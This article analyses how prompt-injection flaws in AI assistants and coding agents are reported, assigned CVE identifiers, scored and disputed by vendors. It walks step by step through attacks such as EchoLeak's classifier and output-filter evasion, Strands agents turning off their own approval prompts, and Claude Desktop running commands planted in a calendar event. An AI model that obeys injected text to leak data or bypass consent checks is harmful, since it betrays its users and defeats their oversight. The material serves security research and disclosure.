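A vendor knows its own product and can often confirm a flaw faster than an outsider, but it also has an interest in the result because CVE records are public. If Rehberger reported the Claude file upload flaw today and wanted an identifier, Anthropic would be the first to decide whether to assign one. Anthropic initially closed his 2025 report of the flaw by mistake.

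A finder can challenge a refusal, but the procedure depends on whether the flaw is already public. For a public flaw, the vendor has 72 hours to respond. If it declines, doesn't answer, or has announced in advance that it won't assign identifiers to such flaws, the case goes to a root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. The root must decide for itself whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must have another CNA assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. That CNA is often a CNA of last resort, which handles cases that no other CNA covers or accepts.

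OpenAI's policy on server flaws might count as an advance refusal to assign CVE identifiers, although the word "generally" in the policy leaves some doubt. If it does count, a root could have another CNA assign an identifier to a publicly disclosed injection flaw in ChatGPT, even if OpenAI did not want to assign one.

A finder who is told that a still-private flaw is not a vulnerability has to go through the programme's dispute process, and the rules don't set a 72-hour limit for that. The finder can therefore get a quicker independent decision by publishing first, but this exposes customers while the vendor works on a fix.

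Version 4.2.0 made one kind of private case easier. If the vendor agrees that there is a vulnerability but chooses not to assign an identifier, a requester that is itself a CNA with suitable scope may assign one without a dispute, or ask a CNA of last resort to do so. The wording is unclear on whether an individual researcher can also ask a CNA of last resort.

The new version also requires a CNA to offer a way to request an identifier without conditions that restrict the work needed to assign it and publish the record. If a vendor accepts requests only through a bug bounty that forbids publication, it effectively gives up its right to decide first (3.2.4).

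A vendor that is not a CNA does not have this right. If a small company makes the mail assistant, another CNA with suitable scope can assign the identifier, though it should make a reasonable effort to notify the company. An outside CNA may also define a vulnerability more broadly than a large vendor would. In November 2026 the security company VulnCheck assigned a CVE identifier to a direct injection that revealed the system prompt of a product called REMS, a kind of finding that Microsoft does not consider a vulnerability.

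AI companies may soon assign CVE identifiers to flaws in other companies' products as well. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which selected AI companies can do so for flaws they discover. They may not assign an identifier if the product's supplier is a CNA. Otherwise, they must wait 72 hours in case another CNA assigns an identifier first.

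If an AI company in the pilot found the mail leak in Microsoft Copilot, it would have to let Microsoft assign the identifier, but it could assign one itself after three days if the leak were in the small company's assistant. Participants should assign an identifier to every publicly disclosed flaw that meets the CVE criteria, regardless of severity, whereas OpenAI's policy for its own products covers only important flaws.

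## What CVE records for injection flaws describe

When a CNA assigns a CVE identifier, it publishes a record that customers and their scanning tools rely on. For an injection flaw, the record's description may be a single sentence. Microsoft's description of EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the best-documented case, attributes the flaw to "Ai command injection" that lets an outsider disclose information over a network. It doesn't mention the email, image or filter involved in the attack. Readers have to consult the finder's report to learn which component failed.

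### How EchoLeak worked

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant Microsoft sells to companies. It searches an employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats and adds what it finds to the prompt. Outsiders cannot use it, but Aim Labs, the research team of the company Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal information from the prompt by sending the employee one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the attack got through each component:

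1. *Retrieval* selects messages related to the user's question, so an email on one subject would rarely reach the prompt. Aim wrote a long email divided into sections, each presented as a guide to a different workplace subject, and repeated its instructions in every section. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics.
2. The *injection filter*, a classifier, should have stopped the email before the model read it. Aim never mentioned AI in the email and addressed the instructions to the human recipient, and the classifier let them through.
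3. The *model* followed the instructions. It chose the most sensitive information in its prompt and wrote it into a web address. Aim's email also told the recipient never to refer to it, so Copilot did not cite it as a source.
4. The *output filter* removed outside links and images written in the usual Markdown notation. Markdown also allows a writer to put the address on a separate line and refer to it by a label, and the filter missed that form.
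5. The *network rule* listed the sites from which Copilot's page could load images. Aim's server was not on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and one Teams address would fetch any page named in the request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the stolen data on to the attacker.

Aim had first found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. With the Teams route, the victim only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question.

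Only the third step depends on the model following an outsider's instructions. The gaps in the output filter and the network rule are ordinary software defects, which an engineer can reproduce every time and fix without retraining the model. Ravia still considers the model's behaviour the core of the problem and calls it an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use privileged data without the user's consent. This idea is close to David C's description of the model as a confused deputy.

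Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application to cause concrete security damage without depending on specific user behaviour. Rehberger had been demonstrating image leaks in working products since 2023, so *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, goes too far in describing earlier prompt injection attacks as largely theoretical. Willison more accurately called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Aim improved on those attacks by removing the need for the victim to point the assistant at the attacker's text.

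### From the report to the repair

Aim spent about three months studying Copilot's inner workings and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 April, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Microsoft attempted a first fix in April but found more security issues around the flaw in May. According to the academic case study, Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers in May.

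Sophos' *June Patch Tuesday digs into 67 bugs* notes that Microsoft published the record on 11 June, one day after its regular monthly updates. Aim, which had withheld its research until the flaw was fixed, released it the same day. Gruss considered five months "on the (very) high side" for a fix and said Microsoft had needed time to bring in the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Microsoft said the attack had not affected any customers.

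Microsoft has said little about what it changed. Its spokesperson told Goldman that the company had updated its products and was adding more layers of defence. According to the case study, which relies on public material, Copilot now strips label-style links and embedded images from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly gave customers options to keep Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts. These changes filter the input and limit retrieval, but don't make the model better at resisting injected instructions.

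The case study does not report any change to the Teams address. Microsoft may have closed it without saying so, but the general problem remained, because an attack published a year later used another Microsoft service in the same way.

### Why EchoLeak has two severity scores

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, which is Critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds its own analysis to CVE records, scored it 7.5, which is High. Both used version 3.1 of CVSS and agreed on six of its eight base metrics:

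| Metric | What it measures | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker can strike from | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | Whether the attacker needs an account | None | None |
| User interaction | Whether another person must take part | None | None |
| Scope | Whether the harm extends beyond what the flawed component's own security authority covers | Changed | Unchanged |
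| Confidentiality | How much the attacker can read | High | High |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | Low | None |
| Availability | How far the attacker can disrupt the service | None | None |

CVSS converts each answer to a number. The first four metrics produce an exploitability score, which is the same for both organisations:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

A High impact on confidentiality counts as 0.56. If scope is unchanged and integrity and availability are unaffected, the NVD calculates the impact score as 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60. Adding the exploitability score of 3.89 and rounding up to one decimal place gives a base score of 7.5.

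Microsoft also counted a Low integrity loss, worth 0.22, which brings the combined impact to 1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.22) ≈ 0.66. A different formula applies when the scope changes, and it turns this into an impact score of 4.72. CVSS then raises the total by 8%:

1.08 × (3.89 + 4.72) ≈ 9.3

Microsoft's score would have been 8.6 if the two organisations had disagreed only about scope, and 8.2 if they had disagreed only about integrity.

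Neither organisation gives its reasons in the record. The choice of scope depends on whether Copilot and the mailbox it searches fall under the same security authority. An analyst who regards Microsoft 365 as a single product would choose Unchanged, while one who regards Copilot as a separate component that exposed other services' data would choose Changed. Microsoft may have counted the attacker's control over Copilot's answer as an integrity impact. The NVD's analysts may have had little information beyond Microsoft's one-sentence description, which mentions only disclosure.

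Microsoft's own scores for similar flaws vary in the same way. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw with the same metrics Microsoft gave EchoLeak, and so the same score of 9.3. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26136* (2026) lists a Microsoft Copilot flaw with the metrics the NVD chose for EchoLeak, and a score of 7.5. Microsoft describes both flaws in almost identical words, as command injection that discloses information over a network. The products differ, so the gap in scores may be justified, but a customer can't tell from the descriptions whether it is.

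### LangChain, GitLab and two coding tools

Records for software that customers install tend to be more informative. An early example, CVE-2023-29374 from April 2023, concerns LangChain, an open-source library for building LLM applications. One of its components answered math questions by asking a model to write Python code and then running whatever the model returned. A prompt injection could therefore run an attacker's code on the computer hosting the application. The record identifies both the injection and the Python function that ran the code. LangChain's developers replaced that function with a library that only evaluates numerical expressions, so the component would no longer run malicious code even if the model produced it.

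Another developer made a similar mistake in MCP Calculate Server, a calculation tool for AI assistants. The server passed unchecked mathematical expressions to a Python function that can run any code. The 2026 record, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE-1427*, has a severity score of 9.8 and cites the CWE entries for both code injection and prompt injection.

GitLab, a platform for storing code and managing software projects, published CVE-2024-3303 in February 2025. The flaw let an attacker use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs. GitLab credited joaxcar, who had reported the flaw through its bug bounty program, and told customers which versions to install. The full record appears in *CWE-1427*, a list kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

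GitLab's description covers the technique and the harm, but not the component that failed. The linked technical reports require special access, so most customers can't find out whether GitLab changed how it builds the prompt or blocked the way the data got out. GitLab was more specific in a record from October 2026, which located the flaw in the code that assembles an AI agent's conversation. One user could insert instructions there and trigger commands that GitLab would attribute to someone else.

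Rehberger found that injected instructions could make GitHub Copilot edit its own settings file so that it would run commands without asking the user. In CVE-2025-53773, published in August 2025, Microsoft described the flaw as command injection that lets an attacker run code locally. It did not mention the model or the settings file.

According to CVE-2025-54135, Cursor asked for approval before editing an existing sensitive configuration file but not before creating a new one. If the file that lists Cursor's external tools did not exist yet, an attacker could use prompt injection to create it and run commands through it. Version 1.3.9 fixed the flaw. Both tools lacked a control on which files the agent may write, which developers can add without changing the model.

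### SearchLeak and CoSnitch

In June 2026 the security firm Varonis published SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), an attack on the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker put instructions in a link to Microsoft's site. When the victim clicked it, Copilot treated the search text in the link as a prompt, searched the victim's mail and wrote an email's subject line into the address of an image.

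According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), two conventional web flaws then let the data out. First, Copilot's output filter turned dangerous page code into harmless text only after the answer was finished, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and requested the image before the filter acted. Second, the network rule allowed requests to Bing, whose image search would fetch a picture from any address it was given. Bing therefore passed the data to an outside address, as Teams had in EchoLeak.

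Varonis considers all three flaws necessary to the attack, so Microsoft could have stopped it by fixing any one of them. Varonis reports that Microsoft has patched SearchLeak but doesn't specify which flaws the patch fixed. This matters to customers because a researcher who found a new way to inject instructions could reuse any flaw that Microsoft left unfixed.

The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* dates the CVE assignment to 4 June. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw Critical on its own scale but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, while the NVD gave it 7.5. For EchoLeak, by contrast, Microsoft's score was higher than the NVD's. The CVSS formula yields 6.5 for a theft of confidential data that needs a click and 7.5 for the same theft without one. A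 disagreement over whether to count the click would explain the gap, although other combinations of metrics produce the same scores.

Varonis's next finding, CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), affected the consumer version of Copilot. This attack also required the victim to click a link containing a prompt. Copilot would normally only place the prompt in the input box, but an undocumented addition to the link's address made the prompt run immediately. The researchers learned of this addition from Copilot's answers when they repeatedly asked it why a prompt could not run automatically.

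The injected prompt could make Copilot search services the victim had connected, such as Gmail and Google Drive. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that the prompt then told Copilot to summarise a web page whose address contained the stolen text. Copilot requested the page, and the attacker read the text in the server's log. Because fetching outside pages is one of Copilot's normal functions, the attack didn't need an image or a gap in a list of approved sites. Varonis also found that a malicious page could write lasting instructions into Copilot's memory when a user asked Copilot to summarise it, much as Rehberger had shown with ChatGPT in 2024.

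Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. In its advisory, Microsoft classifies the flaw as command injection leading to information disclosure and says it has "fully mitigated" the problem. The company says it published the CVE for transparency, since users have nothing to install. The advisory does not mention the automatic prompt, the page requests or the memory.

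The memory flaw could have justified a second identifier under the CVE rules, because it works through a web page rather than a link to Copilot and Microsoft could fix it separately. Microsoft rated the integrity loss as High, so it may have meant the single record to cover the memory flaw too.

Microsoft also rated the loss of availability as High, which is hard to explain because Varonis describes theft and altered memories but no interruption of the service. These ratings produce a score of 8.8. Without the availability loss, the score would be 8.1. If Microsoft had counted only the disclosure mentioned in the advisory's title, it would be 6.5, the same as Microsoft's score for SearchLeak, a similar one-click theft from Copilot.

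### What CVSS captures and what it misses

CVSS suits injection attacks that cause a conventional security harm, such as data theft. In *Beyond CVSS*, written for the bounty platform Intigriti, Barlow (2026) gives the example of an injection that makes a shop's chatbot reveal another customer's order. The loss of confidentiality is the same as if an ordinary programming error had exposed the order.

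The scores also reflect how much injection flaws differ. Of ten of the records that GCVE lists under CWE's prompt injection entry, those with a CVSS 3.1 score range from 4.3 to 9.8. One record concerns nnU-Net, an image analysis program whose developers used a Claude agent to sort problem reports on GitHub. Anyone who opened a report could try to steer the agent, but it had permission only to comment on that report and change its labels. The record lists the losses of confidentiality and integrity as Low. In MoviePilot, an injection hidden in a web page could run any command on the host computer, and the record lists the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability as High.

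No CVSS metric measures how often an attack works. The closest is attack complexity, which is rated either Low or High. Low means that an attacker can expect repeatable success. An injection that works 8% of the time doesn't clearly fit either value, even though an attacker could send it to thousands of people. Rating EchoLeak's attack complexity High instead of Low would have reduced Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 7.5 and the NVD's from 7.5 to 5.9. Ravia reports that Aim's email worked for questions on various topics but doesn't give a success rate.

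In another assessment attached to EchoLeak's record, CISA marked the attack as automatable, which suggests that an attacker could repeat it against many victims with little extra work. The record also has a score from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026, EchoLeak's score was about 7%, higher than for roughly 94% of scored flaws, even though Microsoft had repaired the flaw for every customer the year before. The score can't show how often an individual attempt would succeed.

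The top CVSS rating for confidentiality, High, can apply both to an assistant that exposes one mailbox and to one that exposes a company's shared files, calendars and chats. Varonis points out that an attacker using SearchLeak gained the victim's access to the organisation's data. The same link would therefore do far more damage if a finance director clicked it than if a new intern did. Customers can adjust a CVSS score to their own circumstances, but they need to know which data the assistant could reach, and Microsoft's short descriptions don't list it.

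Version 4.0 of CVSS replaces the scope metric with separate ratings for harm to the flawed product and harm to other systems. This avoids the argument over scope that affected EchoLeak's score, but it can greatly change scores for AI tools. Context7 supplies programming documentation to coding agents, and an attacker could plant instructions in it that made a connected agent steal passwords and delete files on a developer's computer. VulnCheck scored this flaw 9.0 under version 3.1 but only 6.4 under version 4.0, because all the damage occurred outside Context7. MoviePilot's flaw causes damage on the computer running the program, and VulnCheck's two scores for it are almost equal, at 8.8 and 8.7.

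OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has drafted an AI Vulnerability Scoring System to supplement CVSS. It adjusts the CVSS score for factors such as how independently the agent acts, which tools it can use, whether it has memory and how unpredictable it is. These factors address the breadth of access more directly than CVSS does. But because unpredictability is scored for the agent as a whole, two injections against the same agent could get the same adjustment even if one worked ten times as often.

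Barlow still recommends CVSS for data theft through injection, but proposes a separate method for harmful output, which CVSS was not designed to score. Each company would agree with the bounty platform on a rating table based on the type of harm, the audience, the real-world exposure and the company's own worst case. Hateful language would rate higher in marketing for a children's book than on an internal page. Barlow also wants rewards to reflect how repeatable the harmful result is. Intigriti sells this service. A table tailored to one company can't be used to compare products, which is the main use of a public score.

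### How many injection flaws have CVE identifiers

Recent counts of CVE records for injection flaws range from 19 to several hundred, depending on what they include. In September 2022, the month Willison named prompt injection, there were almost none. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) identifies only one entry in the National Vulnerability Database about a flaw in a machine learning model. The entry describes a spam filter from the company Proofpoint that an attacker could evade by first building a copy of the model.

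In the broadest count, Maugeri classed about 0.52% of some 128,000 CVE records, or roughly 670, as attacks that exploit the AI itself. Their recent growth began in 2024. They include other attacks on AI, such as tampering with training data, so if the classification is accurate, only some of them are prompt injections. Maugeri's classifier worked from CVE records, and the paper recommends adding full advisories and other outside sources in future work.

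The narrowest count covers records filed under CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection. GCVE listed only 19 in mid-October 2026. It omits some of the best-known cases. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows that Microsoft first filed EchoLeak under CWE-77, the entry for command injection, and later moved it to CWE-74, a still more general entry for injection of any kind. CoSnitch is filed under CWE-77, as is another Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-24299 (GCVE, 2026).

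The choice of entry varies even within one company. Microsoft sometimes uses the specific entry, CWE-1427, as it did in August 2026 for a flaw in its Edge browser for iPhones. Records from before CWE-1427 existed, such as LangChain's, are not listed under it unless someone has reclassified them.

Searching the descriptions for "prompt injection" would find GitLab's 2025 record but miss EchoLeak and CoSnitch, which Microsoft describes as command injection. The count under CWE-1427 can also include flaws that have little to do with a model following instructions. MCP Calculate Server is on the list, although its developer's mistake was to run unchecked expressions as code, which would be dangerous even without a model.

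The number of records also depends on how CNAs divide the flaws. The Eclipse Foundation gave separate identifiers to two flaws in Eclipse Theia, a programming tool, although the same researcher found both and the same version fixed both. One flaw let an attacker hide instructions in template files, and the other let an attacker hide them in the names of files and folders. Microsoft published CoSnitch under a single identifier, although Varonis describes it as three vulnerabilities.

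These counts exclude flaws that never received an identifier. OpenAI's policy is that it generally does not assign identifiers to flaws on its own servers, so a leak in the web version of ChatGPT could affect millions of people without being counted.

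## When the user approved the action

Vendors also reject reports because the user had agreed to what the agent could do. The user installed the tool, trusted the folder or approved the command, so in the vendor's view the attacker crossed no security boundary. Vendors make this argument mostly about agents that run code on the user's computer, because these agents ask for permission in several ways.

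A *permission prompt* asks the user to approve an action, such as running a command, and may offer to allow similar actions from then on. A *trust prompt* comes earlier, when a developer first opens a folder of source code in a coding tool. It also covers more, since approving it lets the tool act on the folder's contents. An *accepted risk* is a danger that someone has knowingly left in place. A *known issue* is a flaw the vendor has publicly acknowledged, usually on a list of flaws that researchers should not expect a reward for reporting again. Such a list shows that the vendor knows about a risk, but users may never have seen the list, let alone accepted the risk.

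A victim's click only lowers a flaw's severity under Microsoft's ratings, but under the consent argument, a user's approval can mean there was no vulnerability at all.

### Approval steps that an injection switched off

Strands Agents is Amazon's open-source kit for building AI agents. Its python_repl tool runs Python code on the computer that hosts the agent, after asking the operator for approval. A setting turns off the approval request so that the agent can run unattended. AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) describes how a crafted prompt could make the model change this setting itself. The model calls python_repl through batch, a tool that runs several tools at once, and passes the setting along with the code, which then runs without the operator's approval.

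Amazon published the CVE record on 25 August 2026 under the title "Consent bypass" and scored the flaw 9.2 under CVSS 4.0. Since version 0.8.5, python_repl has read the setting only from a value the operator stores on the host computer. Amazon had fixed a similar flaw in another Strands tool three weeks earlier. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026), the tool for running operating system commands let the model set its approval switch as a parameter, so an instruction in a web page or file could turn approval off.

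MoviePilot, which has a record under CWE's entry for prompt injection, had the same design mistake. The program blocked dangerous commands unless the request included a confirmation, but the model supplied the confirmation. An attacker could therefore use a web page to tell the model to send the command and the confirmation together.

A vendor can't plausibly argue that the user consented in these cases. Vendors promised that their products would ask the user or block the action, and the attacker prevented the products from doing so. That violates an explicit security policy, and the CVE definition of a vulnerability covers such violations.

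### The calendar event in Claude Desktop

Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers, connects to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving models access to tools. Programs that provide these tools are called MCP servers. Anthropic distributes some of them as Desktop Extensions, which install with one click and run without a sandbox, with all the privileges of the user's account.

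LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published on 9 February 2026, describes an attack that used two of these connections. The attacker wrote a calendar event with instructions to download and run some code. The user asked Claude to check the latest events in Google Calendar and "take care of it". Claude read the event and carried out the instructions with Desktop Commander, an extension that runs commands. LayerX did not hide or disguise the instructions. It rated the flaw 10 out of 10 and noted that Claude had shown no confirmation prompt.

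Anthropic declined to fix the flaw because it "falls outside our current threat model", Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports. A spokesperson said the attack required a user who had intentionally installed the tools "and granted permission to run them without prompts". That permission would explain why LayerX saw no prompt. The company gave its fullest argument in CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026). It said users decide which servers to run and what those servers may do, so "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices" and by the computer's existing controls.

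LayerX researcher Roy Paz told CSO Online that Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet had asked for permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction. Roy Ben Alta, who runs another AI company, replied that agents exist to chain actions together and that customers should control how they deploy them. Rock Lambros of the security firm RockCyber pointed out that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code, which made it harder to excuse the behavior of Desktop Extensions as how agents work.

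The comparisons show that Anthropic could have added a safeguard. They don't settle whether omitting it was a vulnerability, because the user had also chosen to work without permission prompts. The dispute is over whether a general permission given in advance covers a command that a stranger writes later.

### Before and after the trust prompt

Anthropic has applied the same reasoning to Claude Code. A software project can include a file that defines MCP servers for Claude Code to start. CVE-2025-59536, which Anthropic fixed in 2025, let a malicious project start its server before the developer had answered the trust prompt. CVE-2026-33068, a flaw from March 2026, let a project skip the trust prompt altogether through one of its own settings.

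Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, describes how a malicious server could start as soon as the developer pressed Enter to trust a project's folder, because the project could contain a setting that approved its own servers. Anthropic declined the report. In its view, trusting the folder means consenting to the project's entire configuration, including any servers it starts.

The same program could do the same damage in both situations, but Anthropic treated it as a vulnerability only if it started before the developer had agreed. TrustFall is not strictly prompt injection, because the server starts before the model has read anything. It is still a useful comparison because nobody has to decide how far the model was at fault.

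### Antigravity's known issues

Google released Antigravity, a coding tool built around AI agents, on 18 November 2025, and researchers began reporting prompt injections almost immediately. Google then started a public list of known issues, according to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. Rehberger had already reported some of the flaws in May 2025 to the makers of Windsurf, whose code Google had licensed for Antigravity.

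The list, which Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) reproduces, had two entries: data theft through indirect injection, and injections that made the agent run commands. Willison noted that reports of these issues did not qualify for rewards, although Google was working on fixes. Google nevertheless closed such reports as "Intended Behavior".

The entry on running commands in Google's list applied only if the user had let Antigravity run terminal commands automatically. If an injection ran commands with that setting off, Google wanted a report. The list therefore drew a distinction similar to the one between the Strands and Claude Desktop cases, based on whether the user had withheld permission.

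Mindgard's attack met that condition. Instructions in a project's rules file made the agent overwrite a settings file outside the project. Antigravity then ran the attacker's command every time it started, even after the user reinstalled it. The attack worked with both automatic commands and the agent's access to files outside the project disabled.

Google closed the report on 21 November 2025, two days after receiving it, with a link to the known issues. Mindgard objected that neither entry described the attack, and Google reopened the ticket the same day. On 25 November Google broadened the entry on data theft, which had mentioned only leaks through Markdown, to include tool calls and "other means". The new wording still described data theft, so it didn't cover Mindgard's finding. Google also passed Mindgard's report to the product team, with an initial view that the flaw was not severe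 enough for a reward.

Adam Swanda received a similar answer within a day of reporting a different attack. Deadbits' *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) explains that Antigravity marked its own instructions to the model with special tags but did not remove those tags from web pages. An attacker could add the tags to a page to make its text look like a message from the application. Google referred Swanda to the entry on data theft, although his demonstration wrote a file and leaked no data. Swanda had a weaker case for a vulnerability than Mindgard, because the user still had to accept the new file unless they had turned that review off.

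In January 2026 Google accepted a report of an injection that bypassed a protection the user had turned on. Antigravity's Secure Mode confines commands to a sandbox. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) showed that injected instructions could misuse the file search tool to run a script. Antigravity treated the search as a built-in function and did not apply Secure Mode's restrictions to it. Google marked the flaw as fixed on 28 February and paid a bounty in March.

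A list of known issues saves analysts from handling the same report many times, but it can also discourage useful reports. PromptArmor did not report the attack described in its *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* because Google had already acknowledged the risk. The attack relied on two mistakes that Google could correct without solving prompt injection. Antigravity's default settings barred the agent from opening a file of passwords but did not stop it from printing the file with a terminal command. The default list of approved websites also included a service on which anyone can record incoming requests.

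### Testing the consent argument

Vendors rarely set out the argument in full, but it needs three premises:

1. The vendor warned the user about the risk.
2. The user had a real choice.
3. The tool did only what the user had permitted.

If all three hold, the user has knowingly accepted a risk, much like someone who installs a powerful program from an unfamiliar company.

The first premise depends on whether the warning named the risk. Antigravity's trust prompt warned that an agent might take unsafe actions that could lead to "data exfiltration or data loss". That describes PromptArmor's attack fairly well, but it doesn't indicate that a project could install something that survives reinstallation, as Mindgard's project did.

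Claude Code's prompt became less specific. Before version 2.1, it warned that a project's MCP file could run code and let the developer trust the folder with those servers disabled. The version Adversa AI tested asked whether the developer had created the project or trusted it, and said Claude would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". A server could in fact read files anywhere in the user's account. Adversa AI compared the prompts of four command-line coding tools:

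| Tool | Mentions MCP servers | Lists the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Google's Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| GitHub's Copilot CLI | No | No |

All four preselected the option to trust the folder. Gemini's prompt names the programs that will start, so Google has a better claim to informed consent than Anthropic does for the same behaviour. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may decide where its boundary lies and objects only to how little the prompt discloses. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a project's servers have their own approval prompt, which some sessions skip.

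Even a clear warning may not help a user foresee what an outsider will write. A developer can inspect a project before trusting it, but Datadog Security Labs' *Coding agent project trust code execution before first prompt* says this judgement is hard and perhaps impossible, because the reviewer has to check every place where code could hide and missing one is enough to let an attack through. The calendar attack is even harder to foresee, because the event may arrive months after the user installed the extensions, leaving nothing to inspect when the user gave permission.

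Anthropic advised users to be as careful with MCP servers as with other third-party software. That makes sense for the extension's own code, since users can choose a publisher they trust, but less sense for the calendar event, because the user didn't choose who wrote it.

The second premise, that the user had a real choice, is strongest for Claude Desktop. Geordie AI's *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability* stresses that the default installation cannot run code. The user must have enabled both the calendar connection and the tool that runs commands.

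Antigravity's users had less choice. If they declined to trust a folder, the agent never finished loading. The recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask for approval, and PromptArmor accepted them during setup by clicking "next". Antigravity also had no approval step for MCP tools, so a cautious user could only disable them. In principle users could watch the agent and stop it, but Google designed Antigravity to run several agents in the background.

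When Claude Code runs automatically on a server to check proposed code changes, nobody sees the trust prompt because there is no screen to show it on. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* explains that an outside contributor's proposal could therefore start a malicious server. Whoever set up the automation chose to run Claude Code on outsiders' proposals, but did not approve this particular project.

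Anthropic has since moved further from individual approvals. According to its documentation, auto mode is now the default for sessions in the terminal and in VS Code. In this mode, a second model reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe, though users can still switch to manual approval. The change may improve security, because people who see many prompts can get tired of reading them. But if an injection gets past the second model, Anthropic can no longer say that the user approved the command.

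The third premise is false for two of the Antigravity attacks, because neither user had permitted the agent's action, regardless of the warnings. In PromptArmor's attack, the agent read a file that a setting barred it from reading. In Mindgard's, the agent wrote outside the project although that access was disabled.

In the Claude Desktop case, the user had allowed one tool to read the calendar and the other to run commands, and each stayed within its permissions. "Take care of it" also gave Claude some authority to act on the events, so this case is more debatable than one in which the user asks only for a summary. But the user gave these permissions so that Claude could carry out the user's own wishes, and the attacker used them for something else, which is the confused deputy problem again. If permission to use a tool counted as permission to follow anyone's instructions, the employee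 who connected her mailbox to the mail assistant would have consented to the theft of her messages.

Anthropic did not take that position when it accepted Rehberger's report of the file upload attack, even though it had warned users about such theft. This may be because the upload route was open by default, whereas the Desktop user had added the dangerous tool.

### Insecure defaults and changes made by the user

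The CVE rules also distinguish between settings a vendor ships and settings a user changes. Under the 2024 version, CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities (4.1.4), but should not treat an authorised user's changes to default settings as vulnerabilities if those changes are "well-documented or commonly understood" (4.1.3).

The rule on user changes gives Anthropic its best argument about Claude Desktop, because an authorised user added the tool that runs commands. Most people who install such a tool understand that it can run commands, but they may not understand that a stranger's calendar event can supply those commands. LayerX could also answer that it reported Claude's handling of calendar text as the flaw, not the installation. It complained that Claude passed the text to the command tool without a check, which the user had not configured Claude to do.

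In the case of Antigravity, the CVE rule on defaults favours the researchers. Google's default let the model decide whether a command was safe enough to run without approval, and Rehberger built working attacks against that setting. Google documents the default in its list of known issues, but that is a weak defence under the current rules if the default enables direct exploitation. Listing a flaw there may cost its finder the bounty, but the CVE rules don't accept it as a reason to refuse an identifier.

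Neither rule helps Amazon in the Strands cases. The default setting, which was to ask for approval, was secure, and the operator had not changed it. The model changed it on instructions from an outsider, who was not an authorised user.

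## How injection flaws are disclosed and who gets told

Injection flaws are often a poor fit for coordinated disclosure, which works best when a vendor can finish a repair before anyone publishes the flaw and customers can then install an update. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that patches for machine learning flaws often fix the problem only partly, and can be expensive or make the product perform worse. One technique may also work against many companies' products when the finder has told only one of them. If a product runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can change it without telling customers, and a new version of the model may respond differently to an old attack.

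### Three AI agents in GitHub workflows

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, called workflows, when something happens in a software project, such as an outsider proposing a code change (a pull request) or reporting a problem (an issue). Some projects use AI agents to handle these submissions. The agent reads the outsider's text on a machine that may also hold secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

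The security engineer Aonan Guan found that text in a pull request or issue could make three AI agents on GitHub leak secrets. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes the attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Guan worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University on the last two. The agents wrote the secrets into comments or code on GitHub, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive them. Anthropic's and Google's agents could start work as soon as an outsider submitted the text. With Copilot, someone in the project first had to assign the issue to the agent, without seeing the instructions hidden in it.

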